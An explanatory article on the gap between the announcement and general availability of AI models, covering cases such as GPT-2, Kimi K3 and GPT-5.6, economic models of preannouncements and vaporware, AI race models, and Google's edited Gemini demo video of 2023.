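# Gaps between the announcement and the general availability of AI models

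## What it means to announce a model and what it means to release it

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to write text or software, make images, hold a conversation or carry out tasks. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic bring out new ones many times a year. Customers can often use a model on the day it is announced, but sometimes they wait weeks or months, and a few models never reach them.

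The announcement date is the day a company first publicly presents a named model or product as existing. General availability is the point at which any eligible customer can use it without selection by the company, though often only for payment and only in some countries. The availability date is the day general availability begins, and the gap is the number of days from one date to the other:

gap = availability date − announcement date

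A preannouncement is an announcement of a product that customers can't yet use or buy. If the product ships very late or never, people call it vaporware.

Race intensity is how strongly rivals' progress pushes a company to move faster. Outsiders cannot observe that pressure directly, so journalists and researchers infer it from release dates, which are public and easy to compare across companies.

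Choosing the dates of a model's announcement and release is harder than calculating the gap between them, partly because people can get access to a model in three ways, and each can become available on a different day. People can use the model in an app, software developers can connect their own programs to it through an application programming interface (API), and people can download its weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, and run it on their own machines. A model used through an app or API is hosted, which means it runs on computers controlled by the model's developer or a partner, who can cut off access.

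### From the end of training to general availability

A model exists for some time before the public hears of it. Companies need not publish the date training ended, and Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, gave none in its long announcement of Kimi K3. Internal use can begin before the model is finished. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that, late in development, an early version did most of the team's kernel optimisation, the tuning of low-level code that runs on AI chips. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and published the model's system card, a document on its abilities and risks, on 7 April. Those dates come from *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on the card. The six weeks between them do not count towards the gap between announcement and general availability.

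OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family passed through most of the later stages in a few weeks. Some outside organisations had alpha access, the use of an early test version, and OpenAI showed the models' capabilities to the US government before launch. OpenAI announced the family on 26 June in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) and opened a "limited preview", a period of restricted access in which only people or organisations chosen by the company or a government can use a model. Some companies run such a period through a waitlist, admitting people in batches from a queue of those who have asked for access. OpenAI had no waitlist. According to its *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, it contacted selected organisations itself, approved access to the API and its coding tool Codex separately, and kept the models out of ChatGPT. On 10 July, about two weeks after the announcement, Tarre (2026) reported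 in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* that the models were generally available in the API, Codex and ChatGPT.

Even then, users on the free plan had access to Luna, the smallest of the three models, but not to Sol, the flagship, according to a later version of the same OpenAI help page. Sol still counts as generally available because anyone eligible could pay for it.

A staged rollout, a release that widens in steps by customer group, country, feature or model size, can make the availability date unclear. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI tagged the release note *GPT-6.1 Terra in ChatGPT Work, Codex, and the API* (2026) "GA", for general availability, but told customers in the same note that the model was still rolling out and that access would depend on their plan, region and workspace settings. Customers who got access later in the rollout had a longer gap than those who got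 it earlier, a difference that the note's single date does not show.

Companies also skip stages or return to earlier ones. Google's Gemini 4 Argon entered the Gemini API on 13 October 2026 as a generally available model, with no earlier preview listed. Anthropic withdrew Claude Mythos 5 after launch and later restored it for a set of US organisations.

### GPT-2: 264 days

In February 2019, OpenAI published a blog post and a paper on GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, but did not release the full model. OpenAI's reason, quoted in ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019), was "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology".

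That month, OpenAI released a small version with 124 million parameters (the individual numbers among the weights). A version with 355 million followed in May and one with 774 million on 20 August. In its August post, *GPT-2* (2019), OpenAI said it planned to release the largest version, with about 1.5 billion parameters, "in a few months", but that misuse of the 774-million version or findings from a research partner could change the plan. Neither did, and OpenAI released the weights of the largest version on 5 November. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts 264 days from the announcement to that release, which puts the announcement on 14 February.

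GPT-2 has at least four gaps between announcement and release, one for each model size. The gap was zero or almost zero for the smallest model, about three months for the next, 187 days for the third and 264 days for the largest. The last is the fairest single figure, because the full model was the one OpenAI had announced and held back. A list that recorded only "GPT-2, February 2019" as a release would be off by almost nine months for the full model.

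The reason for the wait also changed. Other developers had released larger language models between August and November. In the post for the final release, also titled *GPT-2*, OpenAI acknowledged this and explained that it had kept to its schedule to give other developers a test case of a complete staged release. By the last months, then, OpenAI was holding the model back at least as much to finish the demonstration as because of any difficulty in getting the model ready.

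### Kimi K3: no days, or eleven

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. Anyone could use it that day in the company's apps or through its API. Moonshot promised to release the weights by 27 July. A countdown page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, showed that 230 people were waiting. Willison (2026) confirmed in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot released the weights, 1.56 terabytes of files, on 27 July.

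People could chat with the model as soon as it was announced, but they had to wait eleven days to run it privately, modify it or examine it. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted on launch day that developers could not yet do any of those three things. The model also launched with only its maximum "thinking effort", the setting for how long it reasons before answering, and Moonshot left the cheaper low and high settings for later updates.

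Hosted access did not stay open to everyone, either. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. The model was therefore generally available but closed to new subscribers.

Press coverage of the launch was just as inconsistent. SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) described the events of 16 July as the announcement of an "imminent release", although the hosted model was already available. The Beijing city government's headline used the verb "releases". Scientific American dated the unveiling to 17 July. That one-day discrepancy is almost a tenth of an eleven-day gap, though it would be negligible in a gap of 264 days.

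### "Experimental", "preview" and "generally available"

A preview label, such as "preview" or "experimental", marks a model that outsiders can already use but that the company does not call finished. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic use these words differently, so a date based on the label can be badly wrong.

Google sorts the models in its Gemini API mainly by how far developers can rely on them. An experimental model is typically not suitable for production use, meaning finished products with real customers. It has tighter usage limits, and Google may withdraw it. Developers may use a preview model in production; Google usually charges for it and gives at least two weeks' notice before retiring it. A stable model usually does not change. Google Cloud, the company's business computing arm, defines "preview" more strictly. It intends previews only for test environments unless it states otherwise,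 and says they last about six months on average.

In an older documentation page, *Experimental models*, Google wrote that experimental models were open to all users and that it released them to gather feedback, get updates to developers quickly, and "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google". The current page keeps the first two reasons and omits the third. This is only a phrase in a developer manual, and it doesn't show how much the motive mattered, but companies seldom write that they release unfinished models partly to show how fast they are moving.

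The length of the gap can depend on whether general availability is defined by label or by access. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in the API as a preview on 18 November 2025 and shut it down on 9 March 2026, 111 days later. Google's release log lists no generally available version. The replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro, launched in February 2026 and still had "preview" in its name in October. Gemini 3 Pro never became generally available by label, but developers could use it from the first day, so its gap was zero under the access-based definition at the head of this section.

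When a preview leads to a finished version, the two may be different products. Google opened a preview of Gemini Omni Flash, a video model, on 30 June 2026 and declared general availability on 27 August. The August version had a new version number and could extend existing videos and produce video at higher resolutions, so Google spent part of the 58 days in between developing the model.

OpenAI uses "preview" in two senses. In a model's name, it means that OpenAI may retire the model at short notice. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but may give as little as two weeks for a preview. For example, in 2025 OpenAI told developers that it would remove GPT-4.5 Preview from the API on 14 July. The API had never offered a full GPT-4.5, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API* (2025) pointed out, though individual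 ChatGPT users kept the preview. "Preview" can also mean that access is restricted, as in the "limited preview" of GPT-5.6, when almost nobody could use the model.

Anthropic separates the two questions more clearly. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Fable 5 as generally available and Mythos 5 as in "limited availability" to customers Anthropic has approved. The wording changes in other companies' catalogues. AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* labels the same restricted model a "Preview" and a "Beta Service", terms that a developer used to Google's terms would take to mean open access.

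*Anthropic's Latest Models* reproduces a statement in which Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, generally available. The gap for such a model is censored, meaning that its length is unknown because the company has not released the model when the gaps are counted. Leaving such models out of an average makes the typical wait look shorter than it was.

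### Commey's four milestones

Commey proposes recording four dates for each model instead of a single release date: the announcement, hosted availability, weight availability, and deployment by a particular kind of user. The paper is mainly about a welfare model of whom a developer delays by withholding an AI model, but the proposal does not depend on it. Kimi K3 was announced and became available as a hosted model on 16 July, and its weights became available on 27 July.

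The fourth date varies by user. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 linked accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI calculations, so a small hospital could download the files on 27 July and have no way to use them. Commey accounts for this with a lag between the release of the weights and the day a given user has the model working. The lag depends on memory, the number of chips, the work of integrating the model into existing systems, and whether someone has made a smaller version. The first three dates are usually on public pages, but finding the fourth requires records of what users did, which hardly anyone keeps.

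The second milestone has only one date for hosted availability, even when some users get access before others. OpenAI opened hosted access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June for the organisations it had picked and about two weeks later for everyone else. A record-keeper could put the difference under the fourth milestone by treating the chosen partners as a separate kind of user, but a fifth date for the end of restricted access would be simpler.

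Commey applies the weight-release part of the scheme to five models: GPT-2, Kimi K3, Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The last three had downloadable weights on the day they were announced. Commey chose the five to show different paths, so they can't be used to estimate how common each path is.

How much the choice of date matters depends on what one is measuring. Commey cites cybersecurity tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, compared open-weight models with closed ones by release date. In July 2026 the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier; in the institute's 2025 tests the lag was six to ten months. Moving Kimi K3's date by eleven days would barely affect such a comparison, but an error the size of GPT-2's 264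 days would be larger than the entire 2026 lag.

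## What an early announcement can achieve, and when it is believed

When a company announces a model before anyone can use it, the announcement reaches buyers, rivals, investors, potential hires, governments, the public, and the developers and testers whose comments could improve the product. The company can gain or lose something with each group. Companies rarely state their motives publicly, so outsiders have to infer them from evidence such as when the company made the announcement, whom it told first and what it did before release.

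### Buyers

The most familiar explanation is that an early announcement stops customers from going to a rival. Suppose a business is choosing an AI tool for the next H months. Its current tool is worth c a month to it, and a rival's tool that it could have today is worth r. The announced product would be worth a per month from month g onwards, and the business thinks it will arrive with probability p. If it doesn't arrive, the business keeps its current tool. Waiting is better than taking the rival's tool if

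c·g + (H − g)(p·a + (1 − p)c) > r·H

Let H = 24, c = 6, r = 10 and a = 14. The rival's tool is worth 240 over the two years. If the announced product is four months away and the business is 90% sure it will arrive, waiting is worth 288. If it is ten months away and confidence is still 90%, waiting is worth 244.8, barely more than the rival's tool. At ten months and 50% confidence, waiting is worth only 200.

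Solving for p gives the confidence that the company needs to create in the buyer:

p > H(r − c) / ((H − g)(a − c))

In the example, the break-even p is 0.6 for a product four months away and about 0.86 for one ten months away, roughly the time OpenAI's video model Sora took to reach customers in 2024. If the product is more than twelve months away, the buyer won't wait even at p = 1. A company can therefore keep this buyer waiting by promising an earlier date or a better product.

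The formula treats a late product as one that never comes, which is too harsh, but delays are common. *Truth or Consequences* (Bayus, Jain and Rao, 2001) studied 123 key software products that were announced before their introduction between 1985 and 1995, and found that 47% were more than three months late. If the buyer expects the four-month product to slip by three months, the break-even p rises from 0.6 to 0.71. The planning horizon matters more. AI models go out of date quickly, and a business that looks only 12 months ahead needs a p of 0.75 to wait four months and should never wait more than six.

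A bigger problem is that the business in this example chooses only once. Suppose it can change tools again in month g, and that each change costs k. If it takes the rival's tool now, it is better off by (r − c)·g in the meantime, and it pays for one extra change if the announced product arrives. Nothing else differs between the two plans, so waiting wins only if

p·k > (r − c)·g

At 90% confidence, waiting for a product four months away is better only if k, the cost of changing tools, is above 17.8, which is nearly two months of the rival's value. For a product ten months away, k has to be above 44.4. If changing tools is free, waiting is never better, however good the announced product is.

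Someone who pays for a chatbot by the month has a k close to zero. A company has a much higher k if it has signed an annual contract, trained its staff, or tested its own software against one model's behaviour. An announcement meant to delay switching should therefore target businesses and developers more than individuals. It should also give an arrival date, which the buyer needs, and come close to a rival's launch or to the season when large customers renew their contracts. Closeness to a rival's launch is weak evidence of this intent by itself, because AI companies now release so many models that almost any date is close to one. Evidence that the company brought its announcement forward would be much stronger.

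### Cheap talk and costly signals

Buyers know that the company wants them to wait, so they have reason to doubt what it says. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. "Coming in the next few weeks" is close to pure cheap talk. A costly signal is a statement or act that would hurt a company more if it could not deliver. Examples include promising refunds and letting independent testers use the model and publish whatever they find. Advertising can also become a costly signal if buyers can sue over it, as Apple's settlement over late AI features suggests.

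*Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005) shows when cheap talk about a future product can be informative. In the model, a firm develops a new product in each of two cycles. Each product turns out to be high quality with probability θ. This probability represents the firm's research ability, which only the firm knows. The firm learns the quality before release and can tell consumers anything. Consumers who wait go without the existing product in the meantime, and no one can buy twice.

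In the second cycle, every firm wants people to wait and has no future reputation to protect, so consumers learn nothing from the announcement. In the first cycle, a firm with a poor product can lie and keep more customers, but consumers will then trust it less in the second. Losing that trust does more harm to a firm that is likely to have a good product next time, so a firm with a poor product admits it if this likelihood, θ, is above a cut-off, and otherwise claims that the product is good. Consumers discount what they hear accordingly and still do better than they would without announcements. There is always another equilibrium, in which everyone ignores announcements.

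In *Vaporware*, Levy similarly found that firms announce an upgrade's release date truthfully if they will release it fairly early, and falsely if they will release it later. When buyers believe a false date, the firm takes market share from its competitor.

Concern for their reputation should give the leading AI companies good reason to be honest, because they expect to announce several more models within a year. A company that is falling behind or running short of money has less to lose if buyers stop believing it. Reputation also keeps companies honest only if buyers eventually find out whether a claim was true. They usually can once the product ships, but if the company quietly replaces the announced product with a different one, they may never know.

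An early announcement can also reduce sales of a company's current product, because customers wait for the new one. The standard example is the Osborne Computer Corporation. According to ITPro's *What is vaporware?*, Adam Osborne's claims about unfinished computers killed demand for the Osborne 1 and bankrupted the firm, although later analysis put part of the blame on other competitive factors. A company that delivers on time recovers many of the lost sales, but one that can't deliver loses them for good, which makes an early announcement a costly signal.

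AI companies mostly avoid losing sales of their current models when they announce a new one early. ChatGPT subscribers don't have to cancel while they wait, because new models usually arrive under the same subscription. Companies risk losing more sales to API customers, who may put off building on a model that is about to be replaced. Overall, though, announcing early costs an AI company less than it cost a computer maker in 1983, which is a reason to trust the announcement less.

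### Harm from a truthful announcement

In the 1960s IBM announced its System/360 computers long before customers could get them, and the US Department of Justice later accused it of premature and predatory announcements. In a 1983 book defending IBM, Fisher, McGowan and Greenwood argued that true information about future products can only help competition, and that lying is unlikely because it would damage the liar's reputation.

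*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) gave economists a reason to doubt the first half of that defence. The paper studies goods that become more valuable to each user as more people use compatible ones. The first people to adopt a new standard bear most of the disadvantage of being incompatible with everyone else, so a better standard may fail to take hold ("excess inertia"). If enough people do move, those still on the old standard are left with few compatible users, and the market may move too readily ("excess momentum").

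Even a truthful early announcement can decide whether a new network replaces an old one. Some customers who would have joined the old network wait instead, so the old network stops growing and the new one has a group of users ready when it opens. Those who waited are better off, but people who already own the old product, and later buyers who would have preferred it, may be worse off. The total effect on welfare can be positive or negative.

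There is some evidence that announcements delay adoption. Choi and colleagues cite a study by Dranove and Gandal (2003) of two incompatible video disc formats, DVD and DIVX, which found that the advance announcement of DIVX slowed the adoption of DVD. In that market k was high, because a household that chose the wrong format had to buy another player. Farrell and Saloner's argument fits chatbots poorly, because one person's chatbot works equally well whatever other people use. It fits better where outside developers write extensions for one company's platform.

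### The Microsoft consent decree

In 1990, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law alongside the Justice Department, opened an investigation of Microsoft. According to Microsoft's account in Judge Stanley Sporkin's *Memorandum Opinion* of February 1995, the FTC considered, among other allegations, that Microsoft had announced a non-existent version of its operating software to dissuade computer makers from leasing a competitor's. The commissioners split two to two and took no action. The Justice Department took over, and in July 1994 it filed a complaint and a proposed settlement, known as a consent decree, that dealt mainly with Microsoft's licensing contracts and did not cover the announcement of non-existent products.

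A law firm representing anonymous clients asked Sporkin to reject the decree. In their memorandum, Reback, Creighton and colleagues (1995) named Garth Saloner among the economists they consulted. When Microsoft's lawyer told Sporkin that the vaporware charge was false, the decree's opponents answered with internal Microsoft documents. In one of them, a manager described how he had responded to the announcement of TurboBASIC, a programming tool from Microsoft's rival Borland.

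Sporkin refused to approve the decree. One reason, according to the U.S. District Court's order (1995), was that Microsoft intended to continue certain anticompetitive practices that the decree did not cover. The Department of Justice appealed, arguing that the decree left it free to challenge such practices later. The appeals court reversed the refusal in an opinion by Judge Silberman (1995), so the case never settled whether Microsoft's announcements had been unlawful. Caldera, another software company, later brought its own claim over Microsoft's preannouncements, in a filing that Techrights (2008) reproduced.

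The word "vaporware" was itself part of the difficulty. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States of America*, written to answer Sporkin's questions about vaporware, quoted a definition that covered Apple's System 7, an operating system that shipped two years late. Until a product ships, outsiders can't tell whether it is late or the announcement was a lie. The Microsoft manager's note was useful because it named the rival product that had prompted the response, which a list of dates could not have shown.

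### Investors, recruits, governments and testers

A company that needs money can use an unreleased model to show investors that its research is still producing results. emlyon business school's *Companies, when to fanfare in product announcements?* describes investors' reactions to new product announcements as mixed at best, so a company can't count on its share price rising. The harm from delays is better established. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 firms that missed their introduction dates and found that announcing the delay cut a firm's market value by 5.25% on average. If investors were the main audience, the announcement would likely come shortly before a funding round, a share sale or quarterly results, and the company would likely make the same claims in its presentations to investors.

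Announcing a model months before the product is ready can help a company attract and keep researchers, who like to work where the most advanced work is being done and to get credit for it. But competitors can also use the announcement to identify people to hire away, and staff may still leave if their work never ships. An announcement aimed at researchers would probably name the people who built the model and include more technical detail than customers need. Google's old statement that experimental models would "highlight the pace of innovation" at the company could have been meant for recruits, but it could equally have been meant for investors or developers.

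An early announcement gives governments and the public time to prepare. If a model is good at finding security flaws, for example, the people who maintain software can fix some of them before everyone has the model. But a company can brief officials and large software makers in private, as OpenAI did when it showed GPT-5.6's capabilities to the US government before launch. A public announcement provides an extra benefit only to people the company can't contact individually, and it may lead to restrictions on the model. A warning that a model is dangerously capable is also a claim that it is very capable, so readers can't tell from the warning alone whether the company is being cautious or advertising. Better evidence of caution would be practical advice on what to do before the release, a plan to release the model once specific work is finished, and signs that the company did that work.

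Getting feedback from testers is a good reason to give early access to a product but a weak reason to announce it publicly. Sporkin's opinion describes how Microsoft let outside developers work with new operating systems before release, under non-disclosure agreements. Microsoft got suggestions for improvements, and customers had compatible programs as soon as the system went on sale. Feedback should visibly change the product, as when Google's Gemini Omni Flash gained new features between its preview and its general release. If the product hasn't changed since the company first showed it, feedback probably wasn't the main reason for the wait.

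### Rivals

Announcing early can discourage a competitor from developing a similar product. Bayus, Jain and Rao modelled this use of vaporware, assuming that a false announcement carries a cost. In a related model by Haan (2003), which Choi and colleagues also summarise, every firm claims to have an innovation, so competitors learn nothing from the claim. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* considers an established firm and a possible entrant that are both unsure how large the market will be. The established firm may falsely announce a product to keep the entrant out. This is risky, because the entrant may also take the announcement as a sign that the firm thinks the market is worth entering.

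Gerlach (2004) found that a newcomer may not announce its product early if doing so might lead the established firm to cut its prices and capture the market first. A small AI company facing a much larger one is in a similar position, particularly if the larger company could copy the idea within weeks.

A rival is easiest to deter when it hasn't yet spent much and could work on something else. The leading AI companies have already spent heavily on competing models, so a demonstration is unlikely to make them drop those models and more likely to make them bring a release forward. An announcement's effect on a rival would therefore show up as a change in the rival's plans, such as a cancelled project or an earlier launch, though the announcing company may not have intended that effect.

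### What models of AI races imply about revealing capability

Several economists and political scientists have asked whether competitors in a dangerous technology race behave more safely when they know how capable the others are. In an early and influential paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) argued that more information usually makes the race more dangerous.

In this model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, a disaster is worth 0, and seeing another team succeed is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When μ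 is high, capability matters much more to winning than reducing safety does.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three cases: teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Putting two teams into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | μ = 2, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
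| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

When enmity and μ are both high, making capabilities public raises the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, it cuts corners only when that capability is low, so the winner cuts corners only if every team is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners whenever the second team is close behind, which is more common than every team being weak. When enmity and μ are both lower, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, because a leader that can see it is well ahead need not take risks.

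*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the strong assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model of states developing a military technology, a lead only raises the chance of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter m for how decisive the lead is. When m is high, the model gives the same result as Armstrong and colleagues' for bitter rivals. When m is lower, public information is safer than private information. In the paper's main example, the switch comes at m = 6. When leads are less decisive, cutting corners gains a team little, and rivals who can see each other's capability respond to this by raising safety faster than rivals who can't.

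Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev falsely boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". If he meant to make the United States give up the race, he failed. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the United States had over 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that this build-up might not have happened if the Soviet Union had backed up its claims. In the same month as the boast, however, the Soviet Union proved it could launch a satellite, Sputnik, and the United States responded by speeding up its own satellite programme, which reached orbit four months later. They explain the difference by the size of the lead, since proof of a lead discourages a rival if the lead is large but spurs it on if the lead is small. The two examples are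 hard to separate because they involve the same countries, the same month and closely related rockets. At the least, both show that displays of capability can provoke a rival.

There is also experimental evidence that competitors who fall behind don't just give up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe kind. Participants in a game have far less at stake than an AI company, but the result goes against the idea that a rival will race less aggressively once it sees how far behind it is.

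The case for disclosure is stronger if competitors can agree, even tacitly, to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studied this after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for AI companies to pace frontier development. In its model, two firms each choose a development speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between those limits. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

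Each firm can promise to develop at a fraction g of top speed for as long as the other does, and to race if it sees the other racing. But a new model stays hidden for a period L before the firm deploys it, so a firm that breaks its promise can race unseen for that long and build a lead of (1 − g)·L. If g is one half and models stay hidden for six months, the firm gains a lead equal to three months of development at full speed before its rival can react.

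Whether the promise holds depends on the effective risk of disaster. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms race regardless of the length L of the hidden period. If it is at least (1 − g)α, they can hold back regardless of L. In between, provided the risk never rises above the upper limit, they can hold back only if L is short enough. In that middle range, firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment.

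An early announcement could partly serve this purpose by shortening the time that rivals don't know about a company's progress. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that what firms observe about each other is accurate, and a company chooses which of its own results to announce. It could present a weaker model and keep its best one secret. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an outside evaluator with access to the company's internal research, such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Such an evaluator could report progress that the company would rather not mention, and no public launch would be needed.

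## The edited Gemini demonstration video of December 2023

A video demonstration of a product is usually more convincing than a promise about it, because viewers feel they have checked the claim themselves. On 6 December 2023 Google announced Gemini, a family of models that take in text, images, audio and video, and published a YouTube video called "Hands-on with Gemini: Interacting with multimodal AI". Google's staff had typed their questions and given the model still pictures, but the video appeared to show a person talking aloud with Gemini while it responded to a live camera feed.

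Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, shared the video as the "best way to understand" Gemini's abilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*. Some journalists took it at face value. TechRadar's *Google Gemini gets us closer to the AI of our imagination* called the video "startling" and said Gemini looked like "a generational leap".

### What viewers saw and what Google did

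In the video, a pair of hands draws pictures and moves objects on a table while a person asks questions aloud. A synthetic voice answers almost at once. It comments on a drawing as it turns from a squiggle into a duck, keeps track of which of three shuffled cups hides a ball of paper, and explains how a coin disappeared.

To make the video, Google filmed a person's hands, then gave Gemini still frames from the footage with typed prompts. Gemini replied in text. According to an Ars Technica report reprinted by Assembly, Google's staff picked the best exchanges and edited them together. They also shortened Gemini's answers, cut the delay before each one, and added voices for both sides of the conversation.

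These edits changed what Gemini seemed to be doing. In one scene, Gemini seems unsure what a toy duck is made of until the person squeezes it and it squeaks. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that Gemini received a still image of the duck and then a typed message about the squeak. In another, the person puts down a world map and asks for a game idea, and Gemini seems to invent a game of guessing countries from clues. Google had typed out the rules and supplied an example round.

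### Rock-paper-scissors and the cup shuffle

On the day of the launch, Google published *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023) on its developer blog, with stills and prompts for several of the video's scenes. Chen first showed Gemini pictures of three hand gestures, one at a time. Gemini described an open hand, a person knocking on a wooden door, and two fingers that commonly stand for the number two. Chen then put all three pictures into one prompt and asked, "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." Gemini answered that it was rock, paper, scissors.

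In the video, a hand makes the gestures silently and Gemini names the game without being asked. TechCrunch called this exchange and the one with the typed prompt "fundamentally different interactions". The typed prompt indicated that the pictures belonged together and showed a game, so Gemini only had to identify the game. In the video, Gemini seemed to work out all of this without help and to choose when to speak.

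The post doesn't establish TechCrunch's further conclusion that Gemini had to see all three gestures together to recognise the game. Chen had asked Gemini to describe the single pictures, not to guess the game, so its literal answers were reasonable.

For the cup shuffle, Chen numbered the cups from left to right and told Gemini that the ball was under cup 3, using the notation "empty, empty, ball". Chen then gave two worked examples, each with pictures of a swap, the numbers of the cups that changed places, and the ball's new position. The ball moved to cup 2 in the first example and to cup 1 in the second. Finally, Chen showed pictures of a third swap and left the answer blank. Gemini correctly wrote that cups 1 and 3 had changed places and that the ball was back under cup 3.

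The video showed Gemini following the ball through a continuous shuffle, but in the published exchange it had to identify one swap and update one position. Only three swaps are possible with three cups, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. A model that picked the pair it had not yet seen would also have been right. Chen acknowledged that Gemini didn't always succeed and that swapping two empty cups sometimes caused errors, but gave no success rate.

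Still, the published exchanges were good results for 2023. 9to5Google thought they showed "a pretty impressive product" even with the different wording. Gemini handles all video as a sequence of frames, according to its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), so giving it still pictures was not strange. The larger difference from a live assistant is that a person chose the frames. A live assistant has to find the few useful moments in a long stream of pictures, decide when the user expects an answer, and give it quickly.

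### The disclosures

Google disclosed most of the editing on launch day, but spread the disclosures across several places. DailyAI's *Did Google cheat with the impressive Gemini demo video?* (2023) quotes text from the first few seconds of the video about "showing it a series of images". The law firm Kelley Drye notes another line at the start, "Sequences shortened throughout". The YouTube description had a fuller note about delays and shortened answers, but viewers had to click "more" to read it. A link beside that note led to Chen's post.

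| Where Google disclosed it | Shortening | Reduced delay | Still images | Typed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening seconds of the video | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| YouTube description, under "more" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Developer post linked from the description | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The opening text only partly disclosed the use of still images, because viewers could easily take "a series of images" to mean the video itself. Those who read everything on the YouTube page but did not follow the link would have learned that Gemini was slower and wordier than it appeared, but not that it received no spoken input.

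Chen introduced the developer post as a guide to "some of the prompting approaches" behind the video, which left some doubt about whether it covered every scene. When Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, asked Google about the video, a spokesperson replied that the company had made it by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text", and pointed Olson to a site on how others could interact with Gemini. Olson concluded that the demonstration had not taken place in real time or by voice. Olson also noticed that the video did not identify the model, which was probably Gemini Ultra, the largest version, which the public could not yet use.

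### Google's defence

Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, responded on 7 December that all the prompts and outputs were real, though shortened. He wrote that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like" and that Google had made it "to inspire developers". Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* reproduces his statement. Four days later Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Google's chatbot Bard, called the video "completely real" at a conference, as Fortune's *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* reported (Robison, 2023).

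Vinyals also offered some evidence in a second video, which showed Gemini answering in Google's developer tool. According to TheWrap's *Google's Gemini Marketing Trick*, some of the short prompts worked as well as the long ones in Chen's post. In one, Vinyals asked whether drawings of the Sun, Saturn and Earth were in the right order, without Chen's hint to consider the distance from the Sun. However, TechCrunch pointed out that Vinyals had first told Gemini that it was an expert on planets and should pay attention to the sequence of objects. Each answer took about four or five seconds, according to an estimate in Android Authority's *Google's Gemini AI is impressive, but that viral demo isn't completely real* (2023).

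The second video weakens the criticism that Gemini could answer only with heavy hints. It also confirms that a conversation with Gemini would have felt much slower than the one in the first video.

Google's claim that the words were real is harder to check. DailyAI reported that a spokesperson described the narration as "real excerpts from the actual prompts". But in a scene with two toy cars, the narrator asks which would "go faster", while Chen's typed prompt asks which is "more aerodynamic" and requests specific visual details. In the rock-paper-scissors scene, Gemini's spoken answer is longer than the one in the post, so shortening can't explain the difference. If Google's account is true, it most likely used other prompts for the video. In that case, critics who compared the video with the post line by line were sometimes comparing two different exchanges, though Google had published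 nothing that would have allowed a better comparison.

Hsiao's defence also doesn't address the main complaint, which was less about the words than about the impression that Gemini was watching and listening. TechCrunch thought no one would have minded if the video had been labelled a stylised representation at the start. It objected to the title "Hands-on", which implied that viewers were seeing the real interactions. TechCrunch refused Google's request to remove the word "faked" from its headline. "Staged" is probably fairer, since nobody has shown that Google invented Gemini's answers.

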